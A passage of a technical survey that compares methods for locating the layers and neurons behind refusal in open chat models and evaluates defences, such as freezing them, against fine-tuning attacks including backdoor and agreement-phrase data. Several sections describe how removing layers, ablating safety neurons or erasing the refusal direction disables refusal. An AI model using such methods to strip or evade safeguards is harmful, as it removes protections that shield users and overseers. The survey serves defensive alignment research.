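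The order of the last two stages is surprising, since judging a request harmful seems to require understanding it. The model may make a rough judgment of harm early and finish interpreting the request later. That would fit over-refusal, since "kill" could trigger a judgment of harm before the model has fully taken account of "process". But the angle gap cannot establish this order, because it only shows where two groups of prompts become distinguishable at one token. The model may have worked out much of their meaning earlier, at the tokens of the question.

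The weight transplants by Zong and colleagues support part of the account, since their best block, layers 8–11, lies inside the Llama-3 band. But that block was not enough by itself, which suggests the other two stages also contribute to refusal.

The later layers must at least keep the signal intact. Lee and colleagues stopped the model from refusing by removing the direction associated with refusal from the residual stream in the final layer alone. So even if the account is correct, fine-tuning the third stage could still be harmful.

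### How firmly the counts fix the edges

Moving one edge at a time can miss the best band. In the following invented example, the entries are refusals out of 721 questions:

| | Upper edge 11 | Upper edge 12 | Upper edge 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower edge 7 | 150 | 160 | 155 |
| Lower edge 6 | 152 | 165 | 172 |

The search starts with lower edge 7, sets the upper edge to 12, then moves the lower edge to 6 and stops at [6, 12] with 165 refusals. It doesn't test [6, 13], which gives 172. A 32-layer model has 528 possible bands, and testing them all on 721 questions would require generating about 380,000 answers. Testing five lower edges with five upper edges would require only about 18,000 and would catch errors like this one.

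Small differences between neighboring bands may also be due to the choice of questions. Suppose adding a layer to the band makes the model refuse 20 questions it used to answer and answer 12 it used to refuse. The number of refusals rises by 8, but this difference would typically vary by about √(20 + 12), or 5.7, with another sample of similar questions, so it is weak evidence that the layer belongs in the band.

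A peak is also weaker evidence of a boundary than it seems, because any finite list of counts has a highest value. Even if refusal depended equally on every layer, refusals would rise at first and then fall if scaling too many layers damaged the model's ability to write. The peak would then not mark a boundary. Only a matched control could rule this out, by showing that scaling other bands of layers raises over-refusal less.

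Li, Su and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the question set. The original code for recognizing refusals was not available, so they built two replacements, one that searched for refusal phrases and one that used GPT-4 Turbo to classify each reply. They compared both with a person's labels on 100 replies per model, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 to 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.70 to 0.93 for the phrase search.

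Neither scorer reproduced the published number of refusals for Llama-2, even before any scaling. For Llama-3, the counts during the search differed in size from the published ones. For Phi-3, where the goal is to find a minimum, the count seemed lowest when the band extended to the model's last layer, far above the published edge at layer 15. Differences in scoring or in how the models generated replies may explain some of these discrepancies. The question sets may also have differed slightly, as Li, Su and colleagues count 731 questions in the original.

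They repeated the search for the upper edge on the original questions and on two new sets of the same size, drawn evenly from OR-Bench's ten categories. They used the GPT-4 scorer throughout, so differences in scoring cannot explain the results. For Llama-2, the new sets produced several peaks, with upper edges at 16, 20, 24 and 29, compared with a published edge of 14. For Llama-3, the peaks were at 13, 16 and 28, compared with a published edge of 12. Gemma's curve on the original questions was too smooth to give a clear edge, and Phi-3 had no minimum on either new set.

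Li, Su and colleagues go a little too far in taking the multiple peaks as evidence that the safety layers are not contiguous. Each count comes from a band that includes all the layers below its upper edge, so a second peak shows only that extending the band raised refusals again after a decline. The higher layers might contain more of the refusal mechanism, or scaling them might make the model cautious for some other reason. Either way, the search has no fixed stopping point, and the published upper edges depend on the questions used to find them.

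The replication took the lower edges from the first step and did not test them. That step gave similar curves for ten sets of harmful questions, so the evidence for roughly where the band begins is better than the evidence for where it ends. An error in the upper edge would change how many layers someone freezes to protect the band. Moving Llama-3's upper edge from layer 12 to 16 would freeze 11 layers instead of 7, and moving it to 28 would freeze 23 of the 32.

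## Other ways of locating safety layers, and how far they agree

Band scaling, the search behind SPPFT, is one of several methods for finding safety layers. Others remove layers, scale them one at a time, or measure how harmful training data affect them. These methods agree fairly often on the rough region but rarely on the exact layers. Agreement matters because a result that such different methods share is unlikely to depend on the details of one procedure.

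### Removing layers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, looked for safety layers by taking layers out. Their method, layer-specific editing (LED), defends against jailbreaks rather than fine-tuning, but it begins with a search that anyone could use:

1. Give the model a harmful prompt that it normally refuses.
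2. Remove a run of consecutive layers, at most half of the network, and let the remaining layers answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, record the removed layers and stop. Stop also if the text becomes nonsense.
4. Repeat for many prompts and keep the layers recorded most often.

A layer can be removed because the residual stream is a sum, and removal only leaves out that layer's contribution. The search picked layers 4–6 in Llama-2-7B and layers 2–6 in Mistral-7B. The researchers chose how many layers to keep for each model, so the width of these bands is not a finding. Across four models, the recorded layers were concentrated near the input.

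The procedure may favor early layers for reasons unrelated to safety. It starts next to the input and stops at the first harmful answer. Removing an early layer also disturbs any later layers that recognize harm.

In a second measurement, Zhao and colleagues changed a few tokens at a time in 50 jailbreak prompts to turn each into a plain harmful prompt and a harmless one. The hidden states of the two versions stayed very similar through layer 10 and diverged from layer 11 on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the lower layers of the chat models they studied do not separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. So removing layers 4–6 can end refusal even though the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts becomes visible only in later layers. The early layers may compute something that later layers use to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

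To edit the model, LED then decodes the hidden state after each layer directly into words and scores the layer by dividing the probability of the harmful answer's first word by that of the most likely word. If "Sorry" has probability 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, the score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Layers that average above 0.5 on jailbreak prompts become targets; in both models, these were layers 29–31. Finally, LED trains the weights of chosen lower layers until the hidden states at the target layers decode to a refusal.

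Zhao and colleagues varied which layers of Mistral-7B they edited. The table gives the average success rate of four jailbreak methods and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of ten.

| Layers edited | Mean jailbreak success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
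| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Layer 13 is not one of LED's safety layers, yet editing it worked almost as well as editing layer 4. Editing layer 26 worked badly, but that layer is only three below the first target, so an edit there has little room to take effect. These results are good evidence against editing late layers but weak evidence for editing layers 2–6 in particular. They also fit Wang and Veitch's finding that edits for truthfulness can succeed in many places.

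### Scaling one layer at a time

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, wanted a single layer whose hidden states would reveal which training examples weaken refusal. Their method, LARF, multiplies one layer's weights by 1 + α and then by 1 − α. Each time it counts refusals on 110 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill time". The layer's score is

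k(ℓ) = max over α of [R₊(ℓ, α) − R₋(ℓ, α)] / α,

where R₊ and R₋ are the refusal counts with the layer strengthened and weakened, and α is 0.1 or 0.2. LARF selects the layer with the highest score.

The highest-scoring layer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was layer 13, with a score of 370. This means the model refused 74 more prompts when the layer was strengthened than when it was weakened if α was 0.2, or 37 more if α was 0.1. Layer 13 also scored highest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 310. The layers chosen in the other models were 16 in Mistral-7B-v0.2, 18 in Qwen2.5-7B, 21 in Phi-3-mini and 25 in Qwen2.

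Li, Li and colleagues started LARF's scan at layer 11 because they took from the SPPFT work that earlier layers lack safety awareness. LARF therefore could not have chosen LED's layers or most of layers 6 to 12, which SPPFT freezes in Llama-3.

The LARF paper tested its choice of layer 13 by using each layer from 11 to 31 to pick the 1,000 Alpaca examples that looked most damaging, then fine-tuning Llama-3 on each selection. The examples picked with layer 13 raised harmful compliance most on all three safety tests. This directly supports using layer 13's hidden states to identify damaging training data, which is what LARF needs the layer for. The experiment did not test whether keeping layer 13 unchanged would preserve refusal.

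### Filtering training data with the chosen layer

LARF scores a training example by comparing it with two reference sets. Both contain the same 100 harmful instructions, in one set with refusals and in the other with harmful answers. LARF averages the hidden states of each set at the last token, after the chosen layer, to get r_safe and r_unsafe. An example with hidden state r then scores

cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe).

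A high score means the instruction and answer together look more like compliance with a harmful request than a refusal, even if their content is harmless.

The scores predict damage well at the extremes. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 complied with 3.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. It complied with 18.5% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, 39.0% after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, and none after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring answers, 872 were in list style, compared with 276 per 1,000 in Alpaca as a whole, and their average length was 349 tokens, compared with 138. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that such answers counteract the short replies that models give when they refuse. That would partly explain why some harmless datasets weaken refusal and others do not.

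Filtering helps much less in realistic use. The researchers drew 10,000 examples from each of three task datasets and removed either the 2,000 with the highest scores or, as a control, 2,000 at random. GPT-4o then rated the models' answers to DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen to be difficult for fine-tuned models. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating, first with random removal and then with LARF.

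| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder (programming) | 28.00% → 22.00% | 14.50% → 10.25% | 37.50% → 31.50% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.50% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 18.75% → 18.00% | 14.50% → 14.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

The average reduction is 2.7 percentage points, and five of the nine are below one point. Most are smaller than the typical difference that Cao and colleagues saw between random seeds, so no single reduction is convincing on its own. But LARF never did worse than random removal, and task accuracy hardly changed. Filtering seems to give a small real benefit while leaving most of the harmful compliance in place.

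### Where safe and unsafe answers separate

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, each ideally standing for one concept. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied such autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B, a base model with 26 layers, and plotted the features for safe and unsafe answers in two dimensions. The two groups overlapped in layers 0–6, began to separate in layers 7–14, were almost completely separate in layers 15–23, and moved closer again in layers 24–25.

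This is later than most other methods suggest, but the text compared here includes the answer, whereas SPPFT's first step compares prompts before the model has answered. The features may therefore partly reflect whether the answer reads like a refusal.

Wang, Ma and colleagues used the features to initialize a LoRA update, then trained it to make the base model refuse. Comparing different source layers tests whether the layers with the clearest separation are also the most useful.

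| Layers that supplied the features | Safe answers | Answers with the worst score |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | 87.6% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 95.4% | 3.8% |
| 15 | 95.4% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 3.2% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% | 2.6% |
| All 26 | 92.4% | 6.2% |

Layer 5, where the plots show almost no separation, did as well as layer 15. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 requests. If so, layer 20 beat layer 5 by four answers, which could easily be chance. Using every layer did worse than using four layers by 22 answers, which is too large a difference to dismiss as chance. Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to noise from layers without safety-relevant information, but layer 5 should be one of those layers, and it did well by itself.

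The experiment also adds refusal to a model that rarely refuses. The best layers for adding it may not be the ones an already aligned model relies on to refuse.

### Four rankings of one model

Methods are usually compared across different models, but Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, computed four layer rankings for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first uses LARF's score, which SLDR computes for all 32 layers to choose which ones to repair after harmful fine-tuning. The other rankings come from three defenses. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a computed change to the weights after fine-tuning. Targeted Vaccine perturbs selected layers during safety training. Surgery uses *attention sinks*, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean.

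| Method | What it measures in each layer | Top five layers, in order | Shared with SLDR's top five | Shared among top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLDR | Change in refusals of harmless questions when the layer is scaled | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 | – | – |
| Panacea | Size of the weight change that most raises the loss on harmful answers | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Targeted Vaccine | Size of the gradient that harmful data produce at the hidden state | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 | 0 | 4 |
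| Surgery | Divergence in how strongly attention heads focus on sinks | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0 | 2 |

Overlaps of this size are close to what chance would produce. Two random sets of five layers out of 32 share at least two layers about 16% of the time. Two random sets of ten layers share 3.1 on average, and they share at least four about 37% of the time.

However, counting exact matches understates the agreement between SLDR and Panacea. SLDR's five layers all lie between 8 and 15, and Panacea's between 8 and 17. Both methods place the important layers in the same part of the network but differ on which layers within it matter most.

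The other two rankings are less informative than they look. Targeted Vaccine's score is 0.992 for layer 0 and between 0.482 and 0.490 for the four layers ranked next, so slightly different data could change the order of all the layers after layer 0. Layer 0 may rank first for a reason unrelated to safety. Hidden states tend to be small near the input, and the model rescales them before using them, so a change of a given size has a larger effect in early layers.

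Surgery's ranking depends on whether its scores are sorted by raw value or absolute size. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues sorted the raw scores from highest to lowest, which put layers 0–4 at the top. Only layer 0 has a positive score, and every layer outside the top five scores below −0.623. Sorting by absolute size, as they did for SLDR, would put layers 0–4 at the bottom.

### Neighboring layers with opposite effects

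A positive SLDR score means that strengthening the layer increases refusals, and a negative score means that strengthening it reduces them. Scores were positive for layers 13 (+200), 10 (+180) and 15 (+135), and negative for layers 12 (−185) and 8 (−170).

The negative result for layer 12 holds at both scaling factors. Refusals are whole numbers, so a score of −185 can only come from α = 0.2, where the strengthened layer produced 37 fewer refusals than the weakened one. Since the score is the larger of the values for the two factors, the value at α = 0.1 must be at least as negative, which requires at least 19 fewer refusals. A positive score doesn't show that both factors agree, because a positive value at one is enough to produce it. For layer 13, though, LARF independently supports the result, since it found the same layer most sensitive in the same model.

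These signs are hard to reconcile with a uniform band in which every layer supports refusal. Band scaling assumes that adding a safety layer to the band raises the number of refusals. If single-layer effects were additive, including layer 12 would lower the number, and scaling layers 12 and 13 together would change it by only 15 (200 − 185). The effects may not be additive, since the weight transplants by Zong and colleagues showed strong interactions between blocks. A band can therefore raise refusals as a whole while containing layers that lower them individually.

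A negative score also doesn't show that a layer makes the model less safe, because all the questions are harmless. Suppose layer 12 helps the model interpret "killing time" as harmless. Strengthening it would then reduce refusals of such questions without affecting refusals of harmful ones. Results for layer 8 give this possibility some support. Its SLDR score is strongly negative, yet Zong and colleagues found that it stood out within layers 8–11, the block whose aligned weights best restored refusal of harmful prompts. The two results are only suggestive because they come from different aligned versions of Llama-3.1. Repeating the scaling with harmful requests would show which layers with negative scores weaken protection.

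Whether a layer increases or decreases refusal matters most for methods that amplify or retrain chosen layers, since freezing leaves a layer unchanged either way.

### How the position varies between models

The next table gives each result as a percentage of the network's depth, from 0% at the start of the first layer to 100% at the end of the last. It treats all layer numbers as starting at 0. If a source counted from 1, its result would be one layer earlier, which lowers the percentage by 3 to 6 points.

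| Model (number of layers) | Method | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat (32) | LED | 4–6 | 13–22% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (32) | Band scaling | 6–14 | 19–47% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32) | Band scaling | 6–12 | 19–41% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32) | LARF | 13 | 41–44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | LARF | 13 | 41–44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | SLDR, top five | 8, 10, 12, 13, 15 | 25–50% |
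| Llama-3.1-8B with separate safety training (32) | Weight transplant | 8–11 | 25–38% |
| Mistral-7B (32) | LED | 2–6 | 6–22% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 (32) | LARF | 16 | 50–53% |
| Phi-3-mini (32) | Band scaling | 11–15 | 34–50% |
| Phi-3-mini (32) | LARF | 21 | 66–69% |
| Gemma-2b-it (18) | Band scaling | 6–11 | 33–67% |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | Sparse autoencoder | 15–23 | 58–92% |
| Qwen2 (28) | LARF | 25 | 89–93% |
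| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | LARF | 18 | 64–68% |
| RealSafe-R1-7B (28) | Weight transplant | 8–11 | 29–43% |

The position of the chosen layer varies a lot between model families, even when the method stays the same. With LARF, it ranges from 41% to 93% of the model's depth. It can also shift between versions of one family. LARF chooses layer 13 in both Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, but layer 25 in Qwen2 and layer 18 in Qwen2.5, even though those two Qwen models have the same number of layers.

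Some of this variation appears with other methods too. In Panacea's experiments, the computed weight change was largest in the early layers of Llama-2-7B, in the middle and final layers of Gemma-2-9B, and in the final layers of Qwen2-7B. LED also places Llama-2's safety layers early, and LARF places Qwen2's late. For the Panacea experiments, Wang, Huang and colleagues gave all three pretrained models the same safety training, so differences in safety data cannot explain the pattern. Architecture or pretraining probably contributes.

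The strength of the initial safety training does not seem to determine where the safety layers are. LED picked overlapping early layers in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, although before any defense Llama-2-7B answered none of the plainly harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues tried and Mistral-7B answered 64.8%. Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 complied with similar shares of DirectHarm4 requests before fine-tuning (9% to 13%), but the layer LARF picked is much deeper in Qwen2.5. Stronger training may make refusal more sensitive to scaling, since LARF's highest score was 370 in Llama-3 and 140 in Mistral. These are too few models to be confident.

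The effect of model size is unknown, because no method in the table was applied to two sizes of the same model family. The models in the table all have 2 to 8 billion parameters. Li, Li and colleagues filtered PubMedQA data for larger models, but published no layer numbers for them. The share of answers with the worst rating fell from 56.50% to 55.75% in Llama-3-70B, from 36.50% to 36.00% in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 26.25% to 20.25% in Qwen2.5-72B. Cao and colleagues measured fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they recorded where hidden states diverged after fine-tuning, which is a different question.

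RealSafe-R1-7B is the only reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before answering) in the table. It learned to refuse from about 15,000 safety examples, a third of them jailbreaks.

The table contains no vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and Li, Li and colleagues list them as untested for LARF. It also contains no mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Scaling a whole layer could hide differences between its experts, and anyone protecting a layer would have to decide separately how to treat the router.

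### Which disagreements are real conflicts

Two methods contradict each other only if they make incompatible claims about the same property of the same model. Many of the results above concern different properties, so they could all be correct. LED's removal test measures control and its comparison of hidden states measures decodability, so the two can point to different depths. The autoencoder results concern answers rather than prompts. Targeted Vaccine and Surgery measure gradients and attention rather than refusals.

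The results conflict more clearly on Phi-3-mini. Band scaling identifies layers 11–15 and LARF identifies layer 21, although both methods scale weights and count refusals of harmless questions. LARF's scan included layers 11–15 and found them less sensitive than layer 21. Some of the disagreement could come from scaling several layers together rather than one, or from the different questions used. But the replication by Li, Su and colleagues also suggested an upper edge far above layer 15. Together, the two results make it likely that the relevant layers of Phi-3 extend well above the published band.

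The disagreement over Llama-3 is minor by comparison. LARF's layer 13 lies just above the band [6, 12], whose upper edge is uncertain anyway.

In Llama-2, LED's layers 4–6 and the band [6, 14] share only one or two layers, depending on how each source numbers the layers. According to both sources, changing the layers they identify changes refusal. If refusal depended mainly on layers 7–14, removing some of those should end it too, and LED should have recorded them often, though it may have stopped before reaching them. Removing three adjacent layers at every position, and counting refusals, harmful answers and nonsense separately, would show whether refusal also depends on the later layers.

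The Qwen results also appear to conflict. LARF and Panacea place the important layers of Qwen2 near the output, while in RealSafe-R1-7B, which has the Qwen2 architecture, the most effective transplants came from layers 8–11. LARF did not scan layers 8–10, and RealSafe-R1-7B had undergone reasoning and safety training that could have changed which layers refusal depends on. Running LARF's scan on all 28 layers of RealSafe-R1-7B would distinguish between these explanations.

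The choice of method affects which layers freezing protects. In Phi-3, freezing only the published band of layers 11–15 leaves layer 21 free to change, and vice versa.

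## Freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning

Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT) freezes the safety layers found by band scaling and trains the rest of the model as usual. It needs no safety data during fine-tuning, and a provider can find a model's safety layers once and reuse the result for every customer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing layers 6 through 12 (counting from 0) leaves the six layers below and the 19 above free to change.

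### Freezing under full fine-tuning and under LoRA

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which computes gradients, meaning how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The optimizer uses these gradients to adjust the weights. Under full fine-tuning, SPPFT blocks the gradients of the frozen layers. Setting them to zero may not be enough, because many optimizers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step even if its gradient is zero. Leaving the frozen weights out of the optimizer prevents this.

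Freezing a layer under LoRA means giving it no trainable update. Lee and colleagues do this in their LoRA experiments.

Li, Yao and colleagues say that SPPFT needs less computation than full fine-tuning. By a rough estimate, the saving in arithmetic is small. The backward pass computes gradients for each layer's inputs and for its weights, and each of these takes about as much computation as the forward pass. A frozen layer in the middle of the model still needs the forward pass, and it needs the input gradients because the layers below it are learning. Freezing a layer therefore saves only about a third of its computation. The published bands cover 16% to 33% of the layers, so freezing them saves between 5% and 11% of the computation in the layers.

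The memory saving is larger. Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every trained weight. Freezing seven of 32 layers removes 22% of the layers' share of this storage. Both savings nearly vanish under LoRA, because it already skips the gradients of the original weights and its own matrices are tiny.

### How much refusal SPPFT preserved

Li, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the four chat models whose safety layers they had located, using SPPFT and full fine-tuning separately, and tested each resulting model on 520 harmful requests. They used three main kinds of training data. The first was ordinary instructions and answers. In the second, the answers opened with a phrase of agreement, which encourages the model to begin every reply that way. The third contained a backdoor, which links a chosen trigger to a behavior the attacker wants.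 The table gives the average rise in harmful rate, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning | SPPFT | Share of the rise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.53 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Answers that open with agreement | 58.03 | 2.84 | 95% |
| Backdoor | 57.93 | 4.42 | 92% |

On ordinary data, full fine-tuning made the average model answer about 133 more of the 520 requests, and SPPFT about 18 more. This gap is much larger than the differences of a few points that Cao and colleagues typically saw between random seeds. Models trained with SPPFT performed about as well on the fine-tuning task as fully fine-tuned models, so SPPFT did not preserve refusal merely by preventing the models from learning.

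The result for agreement data is surprising, because the 19 layers above Llama-3's band should be able to learn to open every reply with "Sure". A plausible explanation is that the training requests were harmless, so the upper layers learned to agree when the band's output did not indicate harm, but did not learn to stop refusing when it did. Full fine-tuning can also change the band and weaken its indication of harm.

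If this explanation is right, SPPFT should work less well when the training data pair harmful requests with compliant answers. Li, Yao and colleagues tested a mild version of this case on Llama-2 and Phi-3 by mixing 50, 100 or 200 malicious examples (5%, 9% or 17% of the total) into 1,000 ordinary ones. They compared SPPFT with full fine-tuning and with Lisa, a defense that limits how far the weights move during training. The harmful rate was again much lower with SPPFT than with full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues overlook this test when they describe SPPFT's evaluation as limited to backdoor and ordinary data. However, their own retest used entirely harmful training data, and freezing the published bands did not preserve refusal.

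### What SPPFT assumes about the user

Li, Yao and colleagues assume that the person fine-tuning the model does not know which layers are frozen, and that the provider has filtered out openly harmful data.

Keeping the location of the frozen layers secret probably matters less than it seems, because training can work around them by adjusting the other weights, even if the user doesn't know where they are. The location would also be hard to keep secret for the four models in the paper, since it is already public and anyone with the weights can repeat the search.

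Filtering the fine-tuning data matters more than freezing the safety layers, because it removes examples that would train the other layers to comply with harmful requests. But filters miss some damaging data, such as the ten examples that Qi and colleagues used against GPT-3.5 Turbo. SPPFT can help with data that filters miss, since it succeeded on agreement data, which can also look harmless to a filter. That result doesn't show that SPPFT would work against every dataset that gets through.

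### Does it matter which layers are frozen?

Comparing SPPFT only with full fine-tuning doesn't show whether the position of the frozen layers matters. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) tested this independently. Its experiments trained Llama-2-7b-chat to accept images as well as text, with SPPFT as one of the defenses, and then varied which layers stayed frozen.

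| Frozen layers | Text-only attacks that succeeded | Attacks with images that succeeded | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 (the published band) | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

The three frozen groups differ in size, so none is a matched control for another. Still, freezing the band's nine layers lowered the success rate of text-only attacks by 17 points, while freezing 17 upper layers protected refusal no better than freezing nothing, so the number of frozen weights cannot explain the band's effect. Chance might explain it, because Cao and colleagues occasionally saw differences this large between random seeds, but freezing the band also worked best against attacks with images.

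The last column supports the premise that a model can learn a new task outside the band. Freezing layers 6–14 did not reduce accuracy on image tasks, whereas freezing layers 15–31 lowered it by 16 points. Over-refusal changed little, with scores between 21.3 and 27.4 across the four runs.

But the protection was much weaker than in the original tests. With the band frozen, two fifths of text-only attacks and nine tenths of attacks with images still succeeded. Learning to use images is a bigger change than learning from ordinary instructions, and images give harmful requests a route into the model that its original safety training did not cover. Either could explain the weaker protection. SPPFT seems to protect the right part of Llama-2, but how much that helps depends heavily on what the model is learning.

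### Freezing individual weights

A layer of Llama-3-8B has about 218 million weights, and many of them may have nothing to do with refusal. Freezing only the weights that matter for refusal would leave more of the model free to change during fine-tuning. Researchers often call units smaller than a layer "neurons", but they define the term differently. Wei and colleagues, whose experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat appeared earlier, use it to mean a single weight.

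They scored each weight w by

score(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|,

averaged over examples, where L is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals. The score estimates how much the loss would change if w were set to zero. A second score, computed on ordinary instructions, measured importance for general ability. In each row of a weight matrix, they selected the top q% of weights for refusal and then dropped any that were also in the top p% for general ability. With q = 1 and p = 2, for instance, a row of 4,096 weights has 41 candidates, and those that are also among the 82 most important for ordinary answers drop out.

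Removing weights selected in this way destroyed refusal, but freezing even two thirds of the model did little to preserve it after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Wei and colleagues suspect that new pathways are responsible. Another possible reason is that the score measures the effect of removing a weight, whereas fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights. Suppose weight A is 0.5 and has a gradient of 0.1, and weight B is 0.001 and has a gradient of 5. Their scores are 0.05 and 0.005, so A is rated ten times as important. But if fine-tuning moves each weight by 0.01, the loss on refusals changes by about 0.001 because of A and by about 0.05 because of B. Freezing the highest-scoring weights would protect A but not B. It is unknown whether Llama-2 has many weights like B, but if it does, that would explain why freezing the weights that control refusal does little to preserve it.

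Freezing fewer weights gave better results in a later experiment. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task while freezing different shares of its safety-relevant weights. They measured the average success rate across direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Weights frozen | Average attack success |
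|---|---|
| None | 53.84% |
| 10% | 33.95% |
| 30% | 21.44% |
| 50% | 18.43% |

Their method ranks weights by gradient size without multiplying by the weight, so it would have ranked B above A. That may be part of why freezing worked better here, but the training data and tests also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. It is also unclear from these four runs how much of the benefit came from choosing the right weights, because freezing a random half of a model might also slow the loss of refusal.

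Freezing more weights brings quickly diminishing returns. Freezing the first 10% lowered attack success by 20 points, while going from 30% to 50% lowered it by only 3. With half the weights frozen, nearly one attack in five still succeeded.

### Freezing directions instead of weights

Kim and colleagues argue that freezing individual weights works poorly because information about safety is spread across many of them. For example, suppose a layer computes one output from two inputs with the weights (3, 1), and the model refuses when this output is high. If harmful requests produce the input (1, 1), the output is 3 + 1 = 4, and the model refuses. If someone freezes only the first weight, fine-tuning can still lower the second to −3, which reduces the output to zero.

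The same weights can also be written as a combination of two directions:

(3, 1) = 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1).

Now suppose we freeze the coefficient 2 and train the other coefficient, c. The weights become (2 + c, 2 − c), so the output for a harmful request is (2 + c) + (2 − c) = 4 for any value of c. Both methods freeze one number and train one, but only the second guarantees that the output for harmful requests stays the same.

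Their method, WSR-Tune, applies this idea to the matrices of a real model:

1. Run harmful prompts with refusals through the model and record the input vectors that each weight matrix receives.
2. Find the main directions in which those vectors vary, and rewrite the matrix in terms of these directions.
3. Score each coefficient of the rewritten matrix by the size of its gradient on the refusal data.
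4. Freeze the highest-scoring coefficients and fine-tune the rest.

Freezing 10% of the coefficients gave an average attack success rate of 14.67%, compared with 33.95% when freezing 10% of the ordinary weights. Freezing half of the ordinary weights also gave a rate above 14.67%, so in this experiment the choice of coordinates mattered more than freezing five times as many weights.

However, the guarantee in the small example does not fully carry over, because fine-tuning other layers can change the vector that a harmful request produces, so the frozen coefficients apply to a different input. SPPFT has a similar weakness, since the layers below its band remain trainable.

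### Separating safety from general ability

Some parts of a model may be involved in both refusal and ordinary tasks. Freezing them could make the fine-tuning task harder to learn, but updating them could weaken refusal.

Researchers at NC State studied the Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a few essential components are enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. They removed components of aligned models to see which abilities suffered, and sorted them into four types: safety critical, utility critical, complex (contributing to both safety and general ability) and redundant (contributing to neither). They report that freezing certain safety-critical components, about 7.5% of the model, kept the model safe as it adapted to new tasks. They also used redundant components, about 20% of a pretrained model, for safety training, so that the model lost less general ability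 as it learned to refuse.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also separated the two functions, but they strengthened the safety neurons before fine-tuning and did not freeze them during it. They defined a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix. They scored each neuron by switching it off and measuring how much the layer's output changed when the model read a harmful request. They counted it as a safety neuron if its score exceeded a threshold for every harmful request in a collection.

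This definition doesn't compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could pick out neurons that matter for any text, but a removal test suggests it doesn't. Switching off the neurons it picked out in Llama-2-7B-chat, about 0.5% of the total, raised average attack success from 4.2% to 87.2%, while the model's average score on two general tests fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised attack success to just 6.0%. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

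The safety neurons mattered most in the early layers. Switching off those in the first ten layers almost eliminated refusal in Llama-2 and Mistral, while Llama-3 required switching off those in the first 16. When safety neurons were switched off from the last layer backward, refusal broke down only when nearly all of them were off. These results are compatible with SPPFT's bands, since the first ten layers of Llama-2 include part of [6, 14] and the first 16 of Llama-3 include all of [6, 12]. But they suggest, as LED's removal search did, that layers before the bands also contribute, and SPPFT leaves those layers free to change.

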